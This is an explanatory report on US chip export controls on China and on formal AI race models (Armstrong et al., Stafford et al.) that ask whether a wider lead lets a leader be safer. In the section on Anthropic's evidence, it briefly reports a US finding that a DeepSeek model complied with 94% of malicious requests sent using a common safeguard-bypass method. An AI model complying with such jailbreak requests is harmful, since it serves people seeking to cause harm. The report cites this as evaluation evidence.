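# A leader's margin and safety in formal AI race models, applied to chip controls on China

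## Chip controls on China and what a race model is

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips that companies use to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American officials defend the restrictions mainly on grounds of national security. Some supporters also argue that the restrictions could improve safety, because a developer that fears a rival is about to overtake it has a reason to skip precautions. A country that keeps its rival well behind may therefore be able to take more care. If the United States denies China advanced AI chips, does the larger American lead let American developers be more careful?

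In its policy paper *2028*, the American AI developer Anthropic (2026) argues that a close race would pressure firms in both countries to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and would make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, argues instead that the controls intensify the race and block any common safety rules, which would need China's participation.

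Part of this dispute is about chips, factories and smuggling, which determine how far the controls hold Chinese developers back. The rest is about incentives, specifically whether a developer with a comfortable lead would use it to be careful. On incentives, the safety argument relies on race models, which are game-theoretic models where racers choose how careful to be while competing to be the first to build a powerful and possibly dangerous technology.

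### Why compute matters

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models. Both jobs require enormous numbers of simultaneous calculations, which ordinary processors handle badly. The specialised chips that handle them well are very hard to make. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that only a few companies can manufacture these chips, which also need a type of fast memory that is in short supply. A government can monitor a few chip factories and their customers much more easily than it can stop ideas from crossing a border.

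For more than a decade, AI models have grown more capable as developers used more compute, and Anthropic attributes most of the historical gains to compute alone. Better methods also matter, but developers find them by running experiments, which use compute too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so its account is not neutral. The standard counterexample is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025, when the controls were already in force.

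A lead in compute is therefore different from a lead in capability or in time (how many months a rival needs to catch up). Chip denial, meaning the American and allied controls that keep advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power from Chinese developers, affects compute directly and capability indirectly.

### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first package of controls in October 2022. It covered advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and Japan and the Netherlands joined somewhat unwillingly. BIS then tightened the controls twice, first by changing the performance thresholds that decide which chips need a licence, and later by adding more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies to its lists. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply advanced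 chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on individual chips changed repeatedly in the same period. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had built the H20 to stay within the limits on sales to China. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). President Trump went further in December 2025, after a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a widely used chip for training and running advanced models, to approved Chinese customers,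 with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse licences for such chips, but would now judge each application separately. The conditions (Federal Register, 2026) are fairly demanding. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and seven other places. The 25% payment is a tariff, due when the chips enter the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

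Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The first shipments came only in August 2026, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology and has restricted H200 imports. According to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November waiting for Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it no longer shipped them, but did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

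As of the start of December 2026, American companies are allowed to sell the H200 and similar chips to China under licence, but Nvidia has stopped selling them there. The arrangement does not cover Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

Limits on chipmaking tools are meant to keep China from making the chips it cannot buy. The crucial tools are lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. China has no access to the newest type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, but it has bought many of the older type, which uses deep ultraviolet light. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous commentator @lithos_graphein (2026) writes that about 350 advanced machines are now in operation and that Chinese factories have kept making advanced chips with the Western tools they could still get.

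A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to close this gap. It would ban sales to China of all immersion scanners, the better kind of deep ultraviolet machine, and the Senate's version would also ban servicing the machines already there. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and it was still a proposal on December 4, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. ASML's finance chief has warned that the law would speed up China's development of rival machines. The warning may be right, although ASML has money at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year,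 according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026).

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some restricted chips reach Chinese developers anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he said the smuggling happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to the manufacturers that build them into systems for data centres. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

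Huang had spent eleven hours with House investigators two days before. Much of the inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. According to the committee's Republican majority, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed (summary cited in Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted none to China.

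Nobody has published an exact count of the smuggled chips. Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis indicate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China. The figure is best treated as one firm's estimate, reported secondhand in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary.

Renting restricted chips was simpler than smuggling them, and for a long time it was legal. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted processor could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) explains. The legality of purchases by foreign subsidiaries was less clear. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips without a licence through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. BIS (2026) responded on May 31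 with guidance that the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms had applied all along.

In November BIS followed with a rule on rented compute, which it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Since November 19 an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million points on the official scale of chip performance, added up across linked data centres so that an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one large customer among several sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,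 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Most of the rule's effect on Chinese compute is therefore still to come, though customers or providers have already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis tally reported by AIAIAI.FYI.

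Chip denial is a matter of degree. Since 2022 the American government has both tightened and loosened its controls, the Chinese government has at times done more than the American government to keep chips out of China, and China has obtained a good deal of compute despite the controls.

### The parts of a race model

Game theorists model this kind of race with a few parts. The *racers* are the decision-makers, which may be companies or countries. Each racer's *capability* is its strength at developing the technology. The leader is the racer with the highest capability, and any racer behind it is a laggard. The lead, Δ, is the difference in capability between the leader and the next racer. Chip denial is supposed to raise Δ by holding down the laggard's capability.

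Each racer then makes a *choice of safety*. Testing a system thoroughly takes time and money that could go into making it more powerful, so a racer that takes less care has a better chance of winning but a higher chance of disaster. The size of the gain depends on decisiveness, the modellers' term for how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part and a slightly slower racer still wins often.

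The *prize* goes to the racer that builds the technology first and without catastrophe. A *disaster*, such as losing control of the system, hurts every racer, including those that were careful. On a convenient scale, a racer values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. Here e is the racer's *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how bad it finds a rival's safe victory. A racer with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and one with e = 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

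### A two-by-two example

Suppose two equally capable racers, A and B, each choose between care and haste. Haste always beats care, but a hasty winner has a 30% chance of causing disaster. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Each racer values a rival's safe victory at 0.1, so e = 0.9. This is strong hostility, since a racer with these values would be indifferent between a safe win by its rival and a gamble with a 10% chance of its own safe victory and a 90% chance of disaster.

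If both racers are careful, there is no disaster, and each gets 1 half the time and 0.1 the other half, an average of 0.55. If only A is hasty, it always wins and avoids disaster 70% of the time, so on average A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If both are hasty, each again has an even chance of winning, but they avoid disaster only 70% of the time, so each gets 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 on average. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

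| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.70 |
| A is hasty | 0.70, 0.07 | 0.385, 0.385 |

If B is careful, A gets 0.70 from haste and 0.55 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 0.385 from haste and 0.07 from care. Haste is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both are hasty. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no racer gains by changing its own choice alone. Both racers would prefer mutual care, but it is not an equilibrium. They therefore run a 30% risk of disaster that they would avoid if both were careful.

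The result depends on the enmity, e, and the risk of disaster. Against a careful rival, care is worth 1 − e/2 and haste is worth 0.70 whatever the enmity, so a racer gains by abandoning mutual care only when e is above 0.6. Below that, mutual care is also an equilibrium. Mutual haste remains one because a careful racer still loses to a hasty rival, and which outcome arises depends on what each racer expects the other to do. A higher risk of disaster can also make mutual care stable. With e at 0.9, the risk would have to be above 45%.

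Neither racer in the table has a lead. If A were so far ahead that it would win even while careful, its payoff would be 1 with care and only 0.70 with haste. This is the intuition behind the safety argument for chip denial. Applying it to the United States and China requires three further assumptions.

One assumption is that capability is visible. A and B know that they are equals, so this is a game of public information, in which every racer knows all capabilities. Under private information, each racer knows only its own capability, and a leader may not realise that it leads. Smuggled chips and secret models make real capabilities harder to judge than those in the table.

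Another is that the race has a finish line, a point at which one racer wins a lasting advantage and the race ends. Many people in Washington expect whichever country builds human-level AI first to gain a decisive advantage over the other. Anthropic wants a large American lead, but it rejects the idea of a finish line and expects an ongoing contest.

The last assumption is that each country is one racer, which treats all American developers as a single player against China. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another, and keeping chips from China does not widen the gaps between them.

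## The view that a wider lead buys safety

Anthropic, which would face less foreign competition if chip controls worked, is a leading supporter of the view that a wider lead buys safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the argument several times since early 2025, and the company repeated it in its May 2026 policy paper.

### The case as Amodei and Anthropic make it

Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, is mostly about power. He expected AI that outperforms almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He was sure that American companies would have them. If Chinese companies did too, China might put more talent and money into military uses and take the lead overall. If export controls kept the chips out of China, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while.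 Because AI can help build better AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The essay gives no reason to think the leader would slow down, and a lead that grows this way is, if anything, a reason to press on.

He made the safety argument soon afterwards, in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. He said that if the two countries were neck and neck, both would find it rational to keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value. Opponents of American safety laws would object that any slowdown would let China jump ahead, and he thought they would be right. A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. Accelerating leaves less time to be careful, whereas export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said, suggesting that the United States could then spend six months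 making its systems safe and still be in front. He offered this as a guess and said that it might not work out.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei described the lead as a "buffer" that democracies could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He did not think a general halt was possible, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement on them. A large part of chip denial's appeal is that it does not require China's agreement.

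Anthropic published its paper while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026). The paper's safety argument, that a close race discourages both precautions and regulation, takes up one short section.

Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028. To get there, Washington would have to cut off China's access to smuggled and rented chips and stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the favourable scenario, Chinese developers do not match 2028's American models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the extra time to set rules for AI. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to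 go better when the American lead is large.

In that same scenario the American lead is still growing. A country that used its lead for safety work would normally see the lead shrink, or at least grow more slowly. Anthropic does not say how much of the 12 to 24 months it expects developers to use for that.

Most of the evidence in the safety section concerns the habits of Chinese developers. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that an American developer wins, but they are weak evidence that a developer becomes more careful as its lead grows, because they compare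 Chinese developers with American ones rather than close races with lopsided ones.

### The model behind the argument

Amodei and Anthropic make their case without a formal model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

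In the model, several racers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each racer draws a capability, c, at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The racer with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

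The payoffs follow the scale introduced earlier, where a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. Only the winner's safety matters, because nobody else builds the AI.

The score subtracts safety from capability, so giving up 0.1 of safety raises a racer's score as much as gaining 0.1 of capability. The maximum capability, μ, therefore measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is 10, racers usually differ so much in capability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, almost any racer that is behind can win by taking slightly fewer precautions.

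Now suppose information is public. Racer A has a capability of 0.9 and racer B has 0.6, which gives A a lead Δ of 0.3. If A chooses a safety of 0.5, its score is 0.4. B can beat that only by cutting its safety below 0.2.

In general, if the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only with a safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster and its prize is 1. If the laggard accepts defeat instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the leader's success is worth 1 − e to the laggard. Losing is therefore worth s(1 − e). The laggard stays behind as long as

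s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ.

Subtracting s from both sides gives −se ≥ −Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader is unchallenged at any safety level up to Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, because its own payoff from winning is s. It therefore chooses

s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the same result with the payoffs written out in full.

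When e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives A a safety of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. A's score is then 0.6, the same as B's would be with no precautions, so A can't take more care without giving B a chance to win. If A tried a safety of 0.5, B would cut its own to just under 0.2 and win, at a risk of more than 80%. B would accept that risk because A's victory is worth nothing to B, while winning still leaves B some chance of the prize. A lead of 0.6 allows A a safety of 0.6 and lowers the risk of disaster to 40%.

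The table gives the risk of disaster for a few leads and levels of enmity.

| Lead in capability (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.75 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 20% | 0% |

With no lead, disaster is certain at any level of enmity above zero. In the earlier two-by-two example, haste carried a fixed risk of 30%, but here a racer can always cut precautions a little more, so two equal racers undercut each other until neither takes any. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real competitors might reach that point gradually, each reducing its safety slightly in response to the other.

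A lead larger than e adds no safety, because the leader is already completely safe. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.6, even though B could overtake A by dropping its precautions. B does not, because it would rather A win carefully than win recklessly itself.

When e is below 1, Δ/e is also the best case, because it excludes threats by the laggard to win with so few precautions that the laggard would be worse off than if it lost. If the laggard made such a threat, the leader could get stuck at a lower level of safety, anywhere down to Δ.

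Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before the racers draw their capabilities at random, when the size of the lead is still unknown. For two racers with enmity e = 1, the average is 67% if μ, the importance of capability, is 1, and 42% if μ is 2. Halving the enmity at μ = 1 also gives 42%. The average falls as capability matters more, because large gaps between the racers become more common.

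### From capability to chips and months

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss chips. In their model the lead comes from a random draw that no government can change. Applying the result to export controls requires assuming that chip denial lowers the laggard's capability. If denial cuts B's capability from 0.6 to 0.3, A's lead rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and with e = 1 the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. A is no more capable or public-spirited than before, but it can now take more care and still beat B, even if B takes no precautions.

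This fits Amodei's distinction between accelerating and holding back a rival. A racer that speeds up by cutting corners raises its score by lowering its safety, while one whose rival loses capability can raise its safety and still win. So could a racer that became more capable without cutting corners, for instance by finding a better method. The model therefore supports widening the lead by any means that leaves the leader's precautions intact, of which denial is only one.

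In the model, a lead of 1 is the amount a racer could gain by dropping every precaution, so a lead of 12 to 24 months has no fixed equivalent. If dropping every precaution would save a developer six months, a six-month lead would count as 1, and the leader could be completely safe even against a rival with e = 1. If it would save two years, a six-month lead would count as 0.25, and the risk of disaster with e = 1 would be 75%. A 12-month lead would then reduce the risk to 50%, and a 24-month lead would remove it.

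Anthropic's target is more than enough under the first supposition, but under the second only its upper end is enough, and only just. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it may change as AI systems become harder to test. Amodei's illustration, with six months of safety work out of a two-year lead, is closer to the first. But if six months were enough for complete safety, an American lead of several months might already be nearly sufficient. The case for a much wider lead would then rest on military and political power, as it does in his 2025 essay.

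Amodei's leader also behaves differently from the one in the model, using a quarter of its lead for safety and keeping the other 18 months. The model's leader keeps no reserve unless it is already completely safe, because it knows exactly what the laggard can do and gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. A real leader has reasons to want a margin, such as customers, military advantage and uncertainty about its rival, and any part of the lead it keeps for these reasons is not available for safety.

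### What the model's creators recommend

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests policies that differ from chip denial. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. They regard mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of racers, since extra racers usually add to the danger. They also suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where a developer gains little by taking risks.

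Sharing technology is close to the opposite of chip denial. It would probably reduce both the lead and the enmity, and since safety depends on their ratio, the net effect on safety could go either way. Armstrong and colleagues do not weigh these two effects against each other. Their paper therefore supports the claim that a larger lead makes a leader safer, other things being equal, but not the claim that governments should create larger leads by holding a rival back.

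Bova and colleagues use the same formula to argue that AI companies should pledge in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing would then be less painful, because some of the winner's profits would go to causes the losers also value. If the companies pledged half the profits, and valued the donations as highly as keeping the money, enmity would effectively halve. At e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%, the same improvement as doubling the lead. Companies might be able to make the pledge binding through contracts, although a winner with very powerful AI might be able to break them. It is much harder to see who would hold a government to such a pledge.

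Critics of chip denial have cited the model too. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra racers sometimes reduce the danger. That finding concerns the number of racers when each knows only its own capability, so it does not contradict the result about leads, which on its own terms favours Anthropic. Ding's stronger objection is that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation with China on safety that Anthropic hopes for, though he accepts that the controls might be justified anyway.

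Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share Amodei's fear of a race to the bottom on safety but want the United States to avoid provoking one. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to build AI far beyond human ability, and they recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others. Much of their disagreement with Amodei is about whether the race has already started. Amodei expects both countries to build the technology as fast as they can by default. If he is right, the United States would lose little useful goodwill by holding China back, but if they are right, doing so might help start the race.

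### What the result needs

In the journal version's abstract, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added a condition, writing that the results point to ways of making AI safer if they persist "in more realistic models and analysis". Several features of the simple model affect whether it can support denying chips to China.

The race model has a single winner and assumes that losing racers cannot cause harm. Anthropic's own evidence conflicts with this, as the company complains that Chinese developers often publish dangerous models as open-weight systems, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A developer that is a year behind can still do this, so a wider American lead would delay the harm but not prevent it. The formula also assumes that the race has a finish line, which Anthropic does not expect.

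In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the racer with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead uses a probability that rises smoothly with the lead, which removes the sharp threshold at Δ/e. When both racers pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. A lead equal to σ gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead twice as large gives it 88%. When σ is close to zero, even the smallest lead is decisive, as in the earlier model. When σ is large, even a careful laggard has a fair chance of winning, and a leader can lose despite a large lead.

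Each racer also chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond as the race unfolds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The paper takes up Amodei's call in September for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up. In what it calls the pacing profile, the laggard always races. The leader goes some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or the laggard catches up. A lead therefore lets the leader pause, but the pause can use up the lead. Two firms that are exactly level also both pause, provided that their systems have not gone too far beyond the safety research. In this model, a neck-and-neck race is dangerous only when systems have passed that limit, whereas Anthropic treats closeness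 itself as the problem.

The leader must also know how large its lead is. Suppose A believes its lead is 0.6 when it is 0.3, perhaps because B has smuggled in chips without A knowing. With e = 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a better-informed B wins by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The risk of disaster is then slightly above 70%, although A was trying to be careful. Such mistakes are plausible because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

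Finally, all racers in the model have the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between racers but do not work out what would happen. In the derivation, the leader's enmity drops out because the leader wins anyway and cares only about winning safely. The e in Δ/e comes from the laggard's decision about whether to accept defeat, so for the United States and China it measures how bad China considers an American victory. If chip denial doubled the American lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but also raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk of disaster would still be 40%.

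## The view that denial can leave a desperate, still capable rival

In the model behind s = Δ/e, a laggard facing a well-informed leader accepts defeat and never uses an unsafe system. A real laggard might use one if it expected to lose otherwise and still had some chance of winning.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race between states over risky technologies such as AI weapons, where this can happen. They find that a race with a clear leader is sometimes more dangerous than a close one. The paper is a draft from November 2022, marked as preliminary. Its introduction mentions the American chip controls, then a month old, but the paper does not evaluate them.

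### How the model works

Two states race to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, both states choose at the same time whether to deploy the technology or wait. Each state below level 3 then has some chance of moving up a level, so a state that is behind may catch up if it waits.

A state that deploys also chooses which version to use. A state at level 2 can use a level-2 version, which is at the limit of the state's knowledge, or a less capable level-1 version that it understands better. Using the most capable version available is full deployment, and using a less capable one is partial deployment. A state at level 1 has only the level-1 version, so it can't deploy partially. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

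Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or have no decisive result, in which case the race continues. Full deployment is more likely to cause a disaster than partial deployment, and a more capable version is more likely to win. If the two states deploy different versions, the more capable one takes effect first, and if the versions are equally capable, the order is random.

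The table shows what one deployment can do, using values from an example in the paper.

| Who deploys what | Wins | Causes a disaster | No decisive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at level 1, level-1 version (full) | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| State at level 2, level-1 version (partial) | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| State at level 2, level-2 version (full) | 14% | 11% | 75% |

Stafford and colleagues use "low-tech performance" for the chance that a level-1 version ends the race, which is 0.13 here. It represents what a laggard can achieve with the technology it already has. The name is a little misleading, because the 13% includes disasters as well as wins, and for a laggard 11 of the 13 points are disasters. A state at level 2 has the same 13% chance of ending the race with a level-1 version, but at a much lower risk of disaster.

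Enmity, e, has the same meaning and scale as before, so losing to a rival is worth 1 − e. Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

### When a laggard gambles

A simplified, one-period version of the game shows the laggard's reasoning. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose unless it deploys now. If it waits, it gets 1 − e. If it deploys and nothing decisive happens, it still loses and gets 1 − e, so its choice depends only on the other two possible results of deploying.

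Let p be low-tech performance and r the risk of disaster from full deployment. The laggard wins with probability p − r, and winning is better than losing by e. It causes a disaster with probability r, and a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e. It therefore deploys when

(p − r)e > r(1 − e),

which simplifies to

e × p > r.

With r at 0.11, e at 0.9 and p at 0.13, ep is 0.117, which is greater than r, so the laggard deploys. It does so even though it is more than five times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, because losing is so bad. If its performance p is only 0.115, ep falls to 0.1035, which is less than r, and it waits, since a 0.5% chance of winning doesn't justify an 11% chance of disaster.

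Waiting is slightly more attractive in the full game, which has many periods, because the laggard may catch up. The difference is small when knowledge grows slowly. If each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level, a laggard with e at 0.9 starts to gamble at a performance of about 0.125, compared with 0.122 in the one-period version.

### Why a tie can be safer than a gap

If the laggard catches up, both states are at level 2. Each can then use the level-1 version, which has a 1% risk of disaster, so neither needs to take the 11% risk. Both still want to win, and in this example both deploy partially.

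Proposition 2 in the paper compares the risk of disaster over the whole race when one state leads and when the two are tied at level 2. Which is more dangerous depends on the product of enmity and low-tech performance. When the product is above a threshold, τ, the laggard deploys and the gap is more dangerous. When it is moderate, the laggard waits and the tie is more dangerous. When it is no more than twice the partial-deployment risk, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and neither case carries any risk.

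Stafford and colleagues prove this for races in which partial deployment is fairly safe, full deployment has an intermediate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Where a race has several equilibria, they compare the ones with the lowest risk, but real states could end up in a riskier one.

A chart in the paper illustrates the result, with enmity on one axis and low-tech performance on the other. It uses a disaster risk of 11% for full deployment and 1% for partial deployment, and each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. A level-2 version has no decisive result 75% of the time. At these values, the model's assumptions limit low-tech performance to between 0.11 and 0.15. The gap is riskier only in the corner where enmity and performance are both high. High enmity is not enough by itself, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning still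 prefers to wait.

Solving the game at these values shows that almost all of the difference between a safe gap and a dangerous one comes from whether the laggard gambles. With e at 0.9 and a performance of 0.13, the laggard gambles, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 44% when one state leads and about 7% when they are tied. If performance is 0.115 instead, the laggard waits and the risk is about 8% in both cases. The gap is then safer than the tie, as the proposition requires, but by far less than one percentage point.

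A laggard willing to gamble can also make the leader less careful. A disaster caused by the laggard would hurt the leader too, so the leader may deploy a riskier version of its AI to win before that happens.

Stafford and colleagues get similar results when a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it, when even the highest knowledge level carries some risk, and when there are more than two racers. They still assume that a laggard can win outright while it is behind, and the result depends partly on that assumption. If the laggard had to close the gap before it could win, it would have less reason to gamble.

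Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

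That result should not carry much weight. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and the players' attitudes to it, were not supported, and they looked at race position afterwards. In their full statistical model, the effect of being ahead was significant only when they controlled for each player's first choice. Players could not cause a shared disaster, and the experiment did not vary how much they minded losing to each other.

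### What chip denial changes

States in this model differ in knowledge and have no separate stock of compute, so applying it to chips requires some interpretation. Stafford and colleagues note that a state's AI abilities also depend on powerful hardware, engineers and data. Chip denial could therefore affect the race in several ways.

Denying China chips most directly lowers its low-tech performance. With less compute, a Chinese developer or government could do less with the AI it already had, which makes a gamble less attractive. Denial also makes it harder for China to catch up, so the gap is more likely to persist and a laggard has less to gain by waiting. And it may increase China's enmity, which makes a gamble more attractive.

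The table applies the one-period rule, with r = 0.11, to a race in which one side is already behind. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for China.

| | Enmity (e) | Low-tech performance (p) | e × p | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.105 | Waits |
| Partial denial | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.117 | Deploys |
| Near-complete denial | 0.9 | 0.115 | 0.104 | Waits |

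Partial denial is the worst of the three because it angers the laggard without weakening it enough. If enmity had stayed at 0.75, partial denial would have reduced the product to 0.098 and the laggard would still have waited. In a race that already has a gap, then, the danger comes from the added enmity, not from weakening the laggard in itself.

Partial denial can also do harm by keeping a laggard from catching up, even if enmity doesn't change. In the example above, with e at 0.9 and performance at 0.13, the risk of disaster is 7% in a tie and 44% with a gap. Denial strong enough to preserve the gap, but too weak to reduce performance much below 0.13, would leave the risk at 44%.

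Nearly complete denial has the opposite effect, and this part of the model supports Anthropic's case for closing loopholes. Smuggled chips, rented compute and older lithography machines could help keep a Chinese laggard in the range where gambling is worthwhile. But the model uses a single performance figure for every level-1 version, whichever state deploys it, so lowering that figure also weakens the leader's cautious option, whereas chip denial would weaken only the laggard's.

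In the same range, better safety methods can lead the laggard to deploy when it would otherwise have waited. At an enmity of 0.9 and a performance of 0.115, the laggard waits if full deployment has an 11% risk of disaster, because the product of enmity and performance, 0.1035, is below that risk. If safety research reduced the risk to 10%, the product would exceed it and the laggard would deploy. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can outweigh the direct benefit of safer technology until the technology is safe enough. A plan to deny China chips while sharing safety research could run into this problem unless the research makes deployment safe enough.

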